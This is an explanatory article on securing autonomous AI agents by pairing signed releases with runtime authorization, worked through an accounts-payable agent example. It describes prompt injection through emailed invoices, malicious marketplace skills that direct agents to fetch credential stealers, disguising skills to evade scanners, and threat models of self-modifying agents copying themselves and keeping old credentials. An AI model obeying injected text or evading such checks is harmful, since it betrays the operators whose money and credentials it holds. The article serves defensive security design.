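# Combining artifact signing with runtime authorization for autonomous AI agents

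## What an agent is made of and what the two controls check

An autonomous AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person or organization without a human supervising every action. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes an agent as usually consisting of a language model that determines the next action, a tool layer that carries it out, and an orchestration layer that keeps the cycle going. Because an agent acts with someone's credentials, whoever runs it has reason to check both the software and what it does.

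Artifact signing lets a recipient check where an agent's files came from and whether they have changed. An artifact is any file or set of files that determines what an agent is, such as code, prompts or model weights. The publisher, meaning the person, organization or build service whose key or identity signs the files, attaches a cryptographic signature. A public log may also record the release. In runtime authorization, a component outside the agent receives each request to act and decides at that moment whether to allow it.

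In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) say that no individual principle they apply is new. They say the setting is new because the planner behaves probabilistically, tools can appear while it is running, and text from strangers can influence its decisions.

### An example agent

Suppose a furniture wholesaler installs release 1.4.0 of an accounts-payable agent from a software vendor. A release is a published, versioned set of agent artifacts. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, matches them to purchase orders and pays suppliers through the wholesaler's bank. It may pay only suppliers on an approved list, and no more than 1,000 euros a day in total.

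The agent occasionally receives an invoice in a format it cannot read, and it may then ask to install an extra skill. When invoices pile up at the end of the month, it may ask to start workers, which are additional agents that process some of the invoices. It may request these actions but has no standing permission to take them.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself only turns text into text. *Phronix* (2026) describes it as stateless and stochastic, meaning it keeps nothing between calls unless the caller puts it back into the prompt, and it samples each answer afresh. The caller is an ordinary program called the harness. At the wholesaler, the harness assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the text of an invoice and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its arguments, for example a payment of 640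 euros. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

A tool is a callable unit of code, such as a file read or a bank transfer. The release holds only the tool's definition, which consists of its name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes. The code itself may run on another company's server, and that company can change the code without changing the release. Surapani and colleagues warn that a new tool or a changed description can expand what an agent can do even when no new code is deployed.

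Skills are reusable packages of know-how. *SoK* (2026) distinguishes them from tools, which have fixed interfaces, and from memories, which only store observations. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes skills that consist of an instruction file in ordinary language, often with scripts and a list of other software the scripts need. The instruction file contains command templates, which the model fills in with text from the user's request or from outside content. The host program then runs the finished command on the user's machine with the user's privileges. Changing the prose can therefore alter the agent's behaviour as much as changing the code. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) rates skills as only partly verifiable before use, while a developer can check a tool's interface against its schema.

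*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides memory into four kinds: the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a store that lasts across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that open other systems. *MalTool* (2026) notes that they are commonly kept in a configuration file on the same device as the agent. A tool does not normally see the conversation, but it inherits the agent's access to the file system, including that file.

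The last part is policy, the rules that bound the agent: here, the supplier list and the daily limit.

| Part | In the accounts-payable agent | What the release fixes | What can change during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program (harness) | The loop that calls the model and runs tools | The code | Nothing, unless someone updates it |
| System prompt | "Match every invoice to an order before paying" | The text | The other text around it in the prompt |
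| Skills | Invoice matching, tax checks | The initial set | New skills; which skills are active |
| Tool definitions | Read mailbox, look up order, pay | The initial set | New tools, new descriptions, remote code |
| Model | The model that reads the invoices | The weights, or only the name of a hosted model | The model behind a hosted name |
| Memory | Notes on earlier invoices | At most a starting set | Almost everything |
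| Credentials | The token for the bank | Nothing; the wholesaler supplies them | Issue, expiry, withdrawal, new acquisitions |
| Policy | Supplier list, daily limit | At most the vendor's defaults | The wholesaler's rules and the total spent so far |

The contents of a run can therefore differ considerably from those of the release. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes installed skills from those visible to the model, those activated and those excluded in a particular run. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that a successful call may also return a new credential, register an account, launch a computer or establish another agent. The same permitted request for a cloud machine can yield one with narrow read access or one attached to a much broader service identity. No list of released files can include these resources, because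 they did not exist when the publisher signed it.

### Digests, signatures and trust roots

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a cryptographic hash function that takes input of any length and returns output of a fixed length. According to the *Digital Fingerprint* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changing a single bit of the data yields a completely different digest. If someone adds one zero to an amount in the vendor's system prompt, the digest no longer matches. NIST also expects such a function to be collision resistant, which means that nobody can in practice find two different files with the same digest.

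A digest does not identify who made a file, and an attacker who replaces the file can compute a new digest for it. A digital signature addresses both problems. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature supports origin authentication, data integrity and non-repudiation (the signer cannot credibly deny having signed). It does not keep the contents secret. One signature over a list of digests can cover every file in release 1.4.0.

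The wholesaler still has to know that the public key belongs to the vendor. That key could be certified with another key, and so on, but the chain has to end at a trust root, which is the set of keys, identities and settings that a verifier accepts without further proof. The closest standard term is NIST's *trust anchor*, which describes an authority that the verifier assumes is trustworthy. At the wholesaler, the trust root might be one line of configuration that names the vendor's key as acceptable for this agent. Anyone who can edit that line can make a different publisher's files pass the signature check.

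### Authentication, authorization and enforcement

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether the request is allowed. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific action. Sharif adds that two copies of the same agent running at the same time are distinct actors and need distinct identities, and that both differ from the principal, the person or organization they act for.

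A decision has no effect unless something can block the action. NIST's *PEP* entry defines the policy enforcement point as the component that enforces decisions when a request for a protected object arrives. NIST has a separate policy decision point compute those decisions. Suppose the wholesaler puts a payment gateway, which holds the bank token, between the agent and the bank. When the agent requests a payment, the gateway obtains a decision and then forwards the payment or refuses it.

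This works only under complete mediation, which means that every protected action passes through an enforcement point. If the agent could read a file containing a copy of the bank token, it could pay suppliers directly without going through the gateway. Complete mediation also explains why the authorization decision belongs outside the model. Surapani and colleagues call model output "an input to authorization", so even a well-argued request to pay still needs to be authorized.

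The decision point consults a grant, a bounded permission that specifies who may do what, to which target, until when and up to what total.

### Two different questions

The first control checks whether the files are the ones the publisher released, and the second checks whether the agent may take a particular action now. On Monday morning at the wholesaler, an installer computes the digests of release 1.4.0, finds that they match the signed list, and verifies the signature. At ten o'clock the agent asks to pay 640 euros to a listed supplier, and the gateway allows it, which leaves 360 euros available. At noon the agent asks to pay 450 euros to another listed supplier, and the gateway refuses because the amount exceeds what is left, even though the agent's files have not changed.

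The reverse can also happen. If someone edits the system prompt on the disk in the afternoon, a fresh check of the files would fail, but the grant still has 360 euros left. The gateway will keep accepting payments within that sum unless the wholesaler has connected the two controls.

The two controls use different inputs. Checking a release requires the files, the signature and the trust root, and the same bytes give the same result later unless the verifier has since stopped trusting the key or the release. Checking an action requires the identity of the running agent, the operation, the target, the amount, the time and a total that changes with each payment.

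A digest cannot stand in for a permission, as in "release 1.4.0 may spend 1,000 euros a day", as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. A digest can identify an agent's files, prompts, policies and skills, but an operator can install the same files twice, launch them under two separate grants, or restore them after a revocation. The authority should not be the same in all of these cases, even though the digest is.

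The same caution applies to anything a publisher writes inside a release. *WebAgents* (Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2026), a design for portable signed agent packages, follows the principle that requirements are not permissions. Each package declares the model capabilities and resources its workflow needs. The user's runtime, the environment that executes the agent, selects the specific tools to supply and keeps the credentials. If the vendor's signed manifest declared a need to pay 5,000 euros a day, the wholesaler would have only a request from a verified author.

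### Four operations to control

Execution covers starting the agent and every action it then takes through its tools, from reading an invoice to sending a payment.

Modification is a change that an agent makes to its own parts, such as installing a skill, rewriting the system prompt, switching to another model or connecting a new tool. Writing to memory is a borderline case. A note that a supplier has moved to Rotterdam is data, but a note to skip the purchase-order check next time would work much like a new line in the system prompt, even though no released file has changed.

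Delegation means passing permission to another agent. The accounts-payable agent might let a worker agent read the mailbox but not pass on its right to make payments. Delegation usually follows a rule called attenuation, which means a delegated grant may allow less than the original grant but never more.

Propagation means making copies or successors, either a second instance of release 1.4.0 or a modified version that replaces the first. It often accompanies delegation, since a new worker without any permission would be of little use, but an agent can also delegate to a worker that already exists or start a copy that holds no authority. Propagation can also multiply a spending limit. If the agent starts two workers and each receives the full daily limit, together they can spend 2,000 euros without either exceeding its own allowance.

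### Threat model

A dishonest publisher can sign harmful files with a genuine key, and the signature will be valid. For example, the vendor might release the invoice-matching skill with a hidden script that sends the wholesaler's supplier list to a competitor.

In a compromised build, the vendor is honest, but an attacker controls the service that turns source code into finished files. Reviewers may find nothing wrong in the source because the attacker adds the harmful code during the build. If the build service also signs the files, it signs the harmful code with the vendor's key.

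An attacker needs no access to either company to supply hostile input. They can email an invoice containing an instruction for the agent to replace a supplier's bank details, an attack called prompt injection. Chu attributes its success to a structural flaw in agents, which typically feed tool output back into the prompt without marking how far to trust it, so the agent treats the least trusted source as authoritative.

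An agent may also misbehave without anyone being able to tell at the time whether it made a mistake, followed hostile text, loaded a tampered part or pursued a goal that no one gave it. The request that reaches the enforcement point is the same in every case. Surapani and colleagues assume that models are unreliable rather than malicious. Zhu and Wang, who study self-modifying agents, make a much harsher assumption, in which the adversary controls the agent's planner, code, skills and configuration and can keep old credentials, copy itself repeatedly and restore earlier versions. The harsher assumption seems the right one for designing a control that has to hold regardless of cause.

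These checks assume that no attacker can forge a signature without the private key or find two files with the same digest. The published designs also exclude different threats. Surapani and colleagues exclude tampering with model weights and compromised hardware, except where these directly affect runtime authorization. Sharif covers tampered models but excludes prompt injection, conceding that the framework would authorize an injected action if the agent's policy allowed it.

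A compromised host is the hardest case, because an attacker who controls the machine may be able to swap files after the check, read keys from memory or switch off the enforcement point. Fenoglio and colleagues assume a trusted runtime, and both papers by Zhu and Wang place their enforcement components beyond the attacker's reach. Sharif, by contrast, counts a hostile operator among the attackers, and proposes keeping keys in protected hardware and using attestation, a signed claim about which code the agent is running. That claim is only as trustworthy as its issuer, so a verifier who does not trust the host would want it to come from the hardware.

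## Signing agent releases and recording them in a public log

The vendor starts release 1.4.0 by tagging a version of its source and running a build. The build service collects the files, lists them in a manifest, signs the manifest and submits the signature to a public log. The wholesaler's installer downloads the result and repeats the calculations before it starts the agent.

### Listing every file

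A manifest lists each file in a release and its digest. An agent's manifest has to include the prompts, skills and tool definitions as well as the code, because they also determine how the agent behaves.

| Part | What the manifest records | What an attacker could change unnoticed if the vendor left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A digest of each file, and exact versions and digests of the libraries it uses | The code that runs the tools |
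| System prompt | A digest of the text | The instruction to match every invoice to an order |
| Skills | Digests of the instruction file and every script | The command templates that the model fills in |
| Tool definitions | A digest of each name, description and argument list | The description from which the model learns when to pay |
| Model | Digests of the weights, or the exact name of a hosted model | The model that reads the invoices |
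| Default settings | A digest of the configuration file | Which tools are switched on, and where the harness sends its requests |

The installer should also reject any file not listed in the manifest. Otherwise an attacker could add a skill to the skills folder, and the harness would load it alongside the verified ones.

For a tool that runs on a remote server, the user can at least record the configuration. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes MCPShield, which stores digests of tool-server configurations in a lockfile, a record of what a user has installed. The digests reveal later edits to the configuration but not changes to the remote code. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) adds that a lockfile digest shows only that the bytes are the same as when the user locked them. They may have been the wrong bytes from the start,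 so the installer also needs a signature from the publisher.

The wholesaler's own rules are not part of the vendor's manifest, but the wholesaler can sign them separately.

### Putting the manifest into one canonical form

A signature covers bytes, and two programs can write the same manifest as different bytes. If one puts the version before the name and the other puts it after, as might happen, the digests will differ and a valid signature will fail verification. A canonical form prevents this by fixing the order of the fields, the character encoding and the spacing.

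The record being hashed also has to keep its fields separate. If a program joined the name and version directly, "agent1" at version 1.4.0 and "agent" at version 11.4.0 would both become "agent11.4.0" and share a digest. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) computes a release's content hash by applying SHA-256, a hash function that outputs 32 bytes, to a canonical record of the name, version, package identifier and sorted source files.

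The program that reads the manifest has to be equally strict. If a manifest contained two version fields, a verifier might use the first and an installer the second. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) has the loader reject any manifest with unknown fields or missing mandatory ones before it checks anything else. The prompt and skill files are best hashed exactly as they are, since a model may react to characters that a reviewer cannot see.

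### A long-lived key or a short-lived certificate

The vendor could sign every release with one key pair that it keeps for years. The wholesaler would enter the public key in its trust root once and could then verify releases offline. But Nesbitt warns that if the vendor keeps the private key on an online server so that the build service can sign automatically, anyone who breaks into that server can sign whatever they like. A stolen copy of the key stays useful until the vendor revokes it and every customer hears of the revocation.

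Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids keeping such a key. McCann and Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, both outline the process, which for release 1.4.0 would run as follows:

1. The build service obtains an identity token from the platform it runs on. The token names the vendor's repository and the release workflow.
2. The build service creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
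3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that workflow.
4. The build service signs the manifest, records the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and discards the private key.

The certificate has expired by the time the wholesaler installs the release, so the wholesaler needs evidence that the build service signed it while the certificate was valid. Version 1 of Rekor returns a signed timestamp with its proof. In version 2, clients fetch the timestamp from a separate service, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*.

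The wholesaler's trust root now holds Sigstore's root keys and the identity of the vendor's release workflow. The entry should name that exact workflow, because accepting any job in the repository would let a test job sign a release. A stolen signing key is of little use once its certificate has expired, but an attacker who can run the release workflow can get a valid certificate without stealing a key. The wholesaler also depends on Fulcio, Rekor and the platform that confirms the workflow's identity.

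Sigstore has released version 2 of its Rekor log. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes the new log as a set of static files that are cheap to host, with a new section each year. According to Sigstore, its command-line client, Cosign, has supported version 2 since Cosign 2.6.0. But Sigstore's *rekor evolution* announces that the public service will keep version 1 as its default for the foreseeable future. Version 2 breaks existing clients, and the move to quantum-resistant cryptography will break them again. Sigstore says version 1 is in maintenance mode.

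### Recording how the build was made

Provenance is a signed statement of where an artifact was built, from what source and by which process. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification. According to Enyedi, a SLSA provenance record contains the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, the environment and the digests of the dependencies.

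SLSA's *Build* defines four levels, L0 to L3. L0 has no requirements. At L1, provenance exists, which helps catch mistakes, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At L2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build. L3 adds protection during the build: one run cannot influence another, and the vendor's own build steps cannot reach the secret that signs the provenance. An attacker who slipped a malicious step into the vendor's build therefore could not use it to forge provenance naming a different source.

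SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November 2025 and still listed it as the current version in June 2026. This version adds a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. McCann and Bhardwaj still describe levels 1 to 4, a numbering that SLSA dropped in version 1.0.

Provenance protects the wholesaler only if the installer compares it with an expectation, such as "built by this platform, from the vendor's repository, at the tag for 1.4.0". The in-toto framework extends this comparison to a whole pipeline. Nesbitt explains that the project owner signs a layout listing the steps and the keys authorized for each, and the key holder for each step signs the digests of its inputs and outputs. He applies this to the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression program. The attacker put the harmful code in the release archive but not in the repository. The release would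 have failed a rule requiring the packaging step's inputs to match the tagged source, because the archive contained additional files.

### Signing model weights

If release 1.4.0 runs on a downloadable model, the weights may come from another company. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry body that hosts SLSA and Sigstore, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes each file in a model's directory, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest through Sigstore or with an ordinary key. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the format of the weights doesn't change.

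The vendor can then include the digest of the model's manifest in its own manifest. The model's publisher vouches for the weights, and the vendor vouches that this agent uses them. Neither signature is evidence about the training data or the model's behavior. For a hosted model, the vendor can sign only the model's name, so users must trust the provider to serve the model with that name.

### The log's Merkle tree

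A log would be of little use if the wholesaler had to download all of it to find one entry. Transparency logs solve this with a Merkle tree, in which every hash covers the two hashes below it and a single root hash covers everything. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for logging website certificates, defines two formulas. H is the hash function, and || means that one string of bytes follows another:

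```
leaf hash = H(0x00 || entry)
node hash = H(0x01 || left child || right child)
```

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish the hashes of log entries from the hashes of nodes. Without them, an attacker could concatenate a node's two child hashes and present the result as a log entry with the same hash as the node. Rekor uses the same formulas with SHA-256, according to library documentation on Docs.rs.

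Suppose the log has four entries, e0 to e3, and e2 records release 1.4.0. L0 to L3 are the leaf hashes:

```
            root
          /      \
       N01        N23
      /   \      /   \
    L0    L1   L2    L3
```

The installer has e2 and a root that the log has signed. The log sends an inclusion proof containing L3 and N01, along with the entry's position. The installer then calculates:

```
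L2   = H(0x00 || e2)
N23  = H(0x01 || L2 || L3)
root = H(0x01 || N01 || N23)
```

If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. To fake a proof for an entry that is not there, someone would have to find a second input with the same hash.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log of four entries has two levels, and a log of about a million entries (2^20 = 1,048,576) has 20. A proof for the larger log needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, and doubling the log adds one hash.

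### Consistency proofs, witnesses and monitors

An inclusion proof covers a single state of the log. The operator could still delete or replace an entry later and publish a new root. A consistency proof shows that an earlier log is the unchanged beginning of a later one. If the wholesaler kept the root of the four-entry log and the log now has seven entries, the operator sends one hash, N456, which covers the three new entries. The installer checks that

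```
new root = H(0x01 || old root || N456)
```

If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the old root would not appear in the new tree. The proof is longer when the old size is not a power of two. For example, growing from three entries to seven takes four hashes. The specification limits the proof to log2(n) rounded up, plus one, which is 21 hashes for a million entries.

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, one for the wholesaler and one for everybody else. Each would pass consistency checks, and the wholesaler could receive a malicious release that nobody else could see. This is called equivocation, or a split view, and people can detect it only by comparing the roots they receive.

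A witness is an independent service that continuously checks the log's consistency. It stores the last root it signed, requests a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. The IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) defines a similar service called a cosigner. If the installer requires signatures from two of three witnesses, any two such pairs share a witness, so the operator could get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least one witness signed both.

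Sigstore said witnessing would come soon after the release of Rekor v2, and NVIDIA describes it as built into the design. Because the public service still uses Rekor v1 by default, a wholesaler cannot assume that witnesses have signed the log root for an ordinary Sigstore release.

Witnesses check that the log keeps one history, but not whether the vendor meant to sign an entry. If an attacker runs the vendor's release workflow and signs a false release 1.4.1, Rekor will accept it. The wholesaler cannot tell that the release is false, but the vendor can compare the log with its own list of builds. Sigstore's blog describes rekor-monitor, a program Sigstore offers for scanning logs. According to Sigstore's *Rekor*, users can also look up entries by public key or artifact, but a search by key would not find the false release because Sigstore signatures use a new key each time. The monitor has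 to search for the vendor's identity instead.

If nobody runs the monitor, the log still holds evidence of the attack, but nobody reads it. Even a good monitor raises the alarm only after publication, so a wholesaler that installs releases immediately may already be running the false release. Waiting a day before installing routine updates gives the vendor time to object, but it also delays security fixes by a day.

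### SCITT, a general standard for signed statements

Rekor and Certificate Transparency each have their own record formats. The IETF's SCITT project (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) aims at a common architecture for signed statements about any product. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes this architecture, and the IETF published it as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the companion document on programming interfaces had reached the RFC Editor's queue, so it was close to publication.

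In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service authenticates the issuer, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof, so the wholesaler can check it without contacting the service. The service must also register its own policy in the log, where auditors can see which rules applied to each entry.

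The statement can be a manifest, a malware scan or an audit report. An issuer may register only a hash of the statement, which would suit a vendor that does not want to publish its system prompt. If the vendor later finds a fault in 1.4.0, it should register a new statement about the same product. The old statement stays in the log, so an installer has to check for later ones.

A receipt is evidence of who made a statement. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register false statements, by mistake or on purpose, and can leave some statements unregistered. They advise recipients not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. The same rule applies to Rekor, because if the wholesaler's installer accepts a signature with no log entry, an attacker can skip the log and avoid the vendor's monitor.

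### Verifying the download

For release 1.4.0, the installer's work comes down to this sequence, and a failure at any step stops the installation:

1. Check that the certificate leads to a root key in the trust root and names the vendor's release workflow.
2. Verify the signature over the canonical manifest, and confirm from the timestamp that the certificate was valid at signing.
3. Verify the inclusion proof and the log's signature on the root.
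4. Compare the provenance with the expected platform, repository and tag.
5. Hash every file, compare the digests with the manifest, and reject missing or additional files.
6. Refuse a version older than one already installed.

The installer must run these checks before any part of the release executes, because an installation script that ran first could disable them. McCann's package format places the signatures in an uncompressed outer archive, so a verifier can read them before unpacking the source files.

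### A signed format for skills

The agent may later ask for a skill that was not in release 1.4.0, and many marketplaces offer little to verify. Bhardwaj reports that the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, let people publish skills without a review, signature or capability declaration. In early 2026, the security company Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 skills listed there were malicious.

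Metere proposes a format in which a skill consists of a manifest, the content and a signature over both. The content is the instruction file with its scripts. The manifest has five mandatory fields:

- A classification label, which limits who may sign and load the skill.
- The declared capabilities, such as reading files under one path, contacting one host or paying up to an amount.
- The signer, as a reference to a key in the trust root.
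- A monotone version, an integer that may only increase.
- A verification level: unverified, declared, tested or formal.

A skill that reads a new invoice format might declare that it reads only the invoice folder. At startup, the runtime looks up the signer, verifies the signature, and checks that this signer is allowed to assign the label and the verification level. It then registers the declared capabilities with the component that controls tool calls. The wholesaler can lock the trust root before the agent reads any outside text, so an injected instruction cannot add a signer.

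Metere treats a signed skill as untrusted code until someone has verified its behaviour. An unverified skill needs human approval for every action that the runtime cannot undo. At the "declared" level, a signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its listed capabilities, and the runtime then approves irreversible actions on that list without asking anyone. This automatic approval goes further than the WebAgents principle that requirements are not permissions. It is defensible only if the signer acts for the wholesaler, because a skill's author should not be able to give the skill the right to pay. The paper is also inconsistent about actions outside the list, which are denied outright in one passage and sent to the approval process in another.

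Metere ran 27,000 simulated trials that tested whether an audit log matched the changes an agent made to a set of files. The trials did not test the skill format or its loading procedure.

### Old versions and wrong registries

Suppose release 1.3.0 had a flaw that let an invoice overwrite a supplier's bank details. The vendor fixed it in 1.4.0, but the old release still has a valid signature and inclusion proof. An attacker who controls a download server could offer the old release as an update, which is a rollback attack. Metere's monotone version blocks this if the runtime has already received a newer manifest for the same skill. A new machine has no record of earlier manifests, so it could still accept the old release. None of the five fields is an expiry date, so an attacker can also withhold a new version indefinitely.

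The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software repositories, closes both gaps by dividing the signing work among several keys. In Nesbitt's account, a targets key signs the list of files and digests, and a snapshot key signs the current version number of that list, which can only rise. A timestamp key signs a short-lived statement that the snapshot is fresh. If an attacker withholds updates, the client detects this when the last statement expires. Only the timestamp key has to be online, and a thief who takes it cannot add a file or change a digest. A root key, kept offline, determines which other keys are valid. If the vendor needs to return to older code, it can republish it under a higher version number.

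McCann also notes that a publisher's signature does not show which registry (the server that distributes packages) delivered a file. If the vendor uploads the same signed package to two registries, the signatures are identical. This matters when a company uses a private and a public registry together. The wholesaler might keep an internal tax-check skill in its private registry, and an attacker could publish a skill with the same name and a higher version number in the public one. An installer that searches both may choose the attacker's skill. This attack is called dependency confusion, and the researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated it in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft and more than 30 other organizations.

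Requiring a particular signer for each package name would alone stop this attack, provided the installer enforces it. McCann's design adds evidence of the delivery route. Each registry countersigns a package with its own key after checking the publisher's signature, the content hash and the publisher's right to the name. The wholesaler records which registry is responsible for which names, along with a fingerprint of that registry's key, and the installer rejects packages from anywhere else. In McCann's measurements, the whole check took one to two milliseconds. None of the eight package systems he compared combines all of these protections. NuGet, Microsoft's package system, comes closest, but its registry signatures are optional, and by default it does not check them at installation.

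McCann, who works for a company that builds a platform on this design, calculates that dependency confusion has zero probability of succeeding under assumptions that exclude stolen keys and a compromised private registry. The result also requires that the attacker cannot edit the fingerprint. But the basic design stores the fingerprint in the installer's configuration file, which his threat model lets the attacker change. The attacker could therefore replace the fingerprint with that of a hostile registry. McCann recommends keeping the fingerprints in a separate file with its own integrity protection.

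## What a valid signature leaves undecided

When every check on release 1.4.0 passes, the wholesaler knows that the files came from the vendor's release workflow and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't know whether the workflow built what the vendor intended, whether a skill's author meant well, or what the agent will do with future invoices.

### A genuine build can release malicious files

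TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, according to TanStack's *Postmortem*. Installing one ran a program that collected credentials for cloud services and code repositories and sent them to the attacker. If the victim maintained npm packages, the program republished those with the same malware. SLSA reports that the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other companies.

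The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from outside the project, and an automated job ran the proposed code before anyone had approved it. That code left altered files in a cache that several of the project's jobs shared. Hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated, harmless change, and the release workflow loaded the altered files. The malicious code then took the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish, so the attacker didn't need a maintainer's password or a forged signature.

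Every malicious package therefore had valid provenance. According to SLSA, the provenance correctly recorded that a GitHub-hosted machine had built the package from TanStack's own repository, using the release workflow on the main branch. Nobody could have distinguished it from the provenance of an ordinary release, so a customer who checked the builder, repository and workflow against the expected values would have found no mismatch.

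The provenance could not show whether TanStack meant to run the code that ran. A build platform can record only the activity visible to it, which here was a genuine workflow running an attacker's code.

The tests failed, so the release workflow never reached its publishing step. The malicious code published the packages anyway by contacting the registry directly. TanStack acknowledges that once a project has set up this kind of publishing, any code running in the workflow can obtain a publishing token and use it without anyone reviewing the individual publication. The registry authenticated the workflow correctly, but nobody separately decided whether these 84 versions should be published.

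#### The dispute over the build level

Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported on the day of the attack that the packages carried valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, the strictest level. SLSA replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. TanStack's build broke both of Level 3's isolation rules, because its jobs shared a cache and code in the build could reach the signing identity. SLSA concludes that a platform meeting Level 3 would have prevented this attack.

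SLSA has an interest in defending its specification, but the correction follows from the published definition of L3. An L3 platform would still faithfully build a package from malicious source code that had passed review. SLSA acknowledges that isolation does not ensure that the source or the build configuration is benign. It also notes that projects on GitHub currently reach L3 by calling a shared workflow, so customers have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

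Rebuilding is a stronger check on this attack. If an independent party had built the same TanStack source on a clean machine, the result would not have contained the malware, and comparing the two builds would have exposed the difference. Nesbitt explains that an in-toto layout can require matching output from two independent builders before a package is accepted. The comparison works only when the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same bytes. It also would not catch malicious source, because two honest builders would still produce matching packages.

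#### How people found the attack

An outside researcher publicly reported the attack 20 to 30 minutes after the first malicious versions appeared. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the compromise from third parties. It considers itself lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to notice. A more careful attacker could have continued for hours longer.

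A monitor that only compared new releases with a list of genuine builds might have missed the attack, because both batches of packages came from real runs of the release workflow. SLSA points out, however, that both runs ended in failure, and that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

Waiting before installing new releases would have protected customers even without an alert from TanStack. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. At the time, OpenAI was introducing software to check provenance and new package-manager settings, including a minimum age for releases. The two devices did not yet have the updated settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The minimum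 age seems more likely than the provenance check to have stopped it, since the malicious release had valid provenance.

The affected repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's applications. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had signed malware with them, but it replaced them and asked macOS users to update their applications by 12 June.

### A signed skill can be harmful by design

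TanStack was an honest publisher whose build went wrong. In the campaign that Koi Security named ClawHavoc, attackers published skills written to do harm, and Koi found 341 of them on the OpenClaw marketplace. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu et al., 2026) describes instruction files that told the agent to download and run a program, supposedly as an installation step. The program stole browser credentials, stored passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the agent downloaded it separately, a manifest of the skill's files would have covered the instruction but not the malware.

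The marketplace did not require signatures, and Ji and colleagues do not report that any of the skills had one, so ClawHavoc does not show a signature check failing. Signatures alone would have added little protection, because the attackers could have signed the skills with their own keys.

A wholesaler that accepted only signers it already knew would have rejected these skills. That protection depends on which signers the wholesaler chooses, and the restriction excludes most of what a public marketplace offers. A reviewer could instead examine each skill and sign the harmless ones, as in Metere's "declared" level, but the signature would then be only as reliable as the examination.

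#### How scanners performed

Many reviewers would rely on a scanner, a program that inspects a skill's files before installation and allows or blocks them. Ji and colleagues tested eight scanners on 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of the OpenClaw marketplace. They used a tool called SkillCloak to disguise the skills while keeping the harmful behaviour, either by rewriting the suspicious content or by concealing it until the skill ran. They counted how often a scanner that had flagged the original skill passed the disguised one.

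With the concealed content, more than 90% of the skills got past every scanner. Most scanners that search for fixed patterns passed more than 80% of the rewritten skills, although one passed only 68%. A Cisco scanner that combines patterns with a language model passed 96%. Ji and colleagues ran the two scanners that relied on a language model on only 100 randomly chosen skills, because scanning all of them would have cost too much.

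Two commercial coding agents also showed no detectable loss of performance when they used disguised skills on a benchmark of 87 tasks.

These figures describe how scanners perform once attackers adapt, so they do not mean that scanners miss 90% of all malicious skills. Ji and colleagues chose skills that matched published lists of known malware, so that there was a detection to evade. They also assumed that the attacker could read the scanner's rules, which is realistic because the scanners are open source. A reviewer who relied on such a scan to decide which skills to sign would also sign any malicious skills it missed.

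#### Running the skill in a sandbox

Ji and colleagues also built SkillDetonate, which gives the skill to an agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and monitors what happens at the operating-system level. It replaces sensitive files with marked dummy data. It reports the skill as malicious if marked data goes to an unapproved address, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs an untrusted program.

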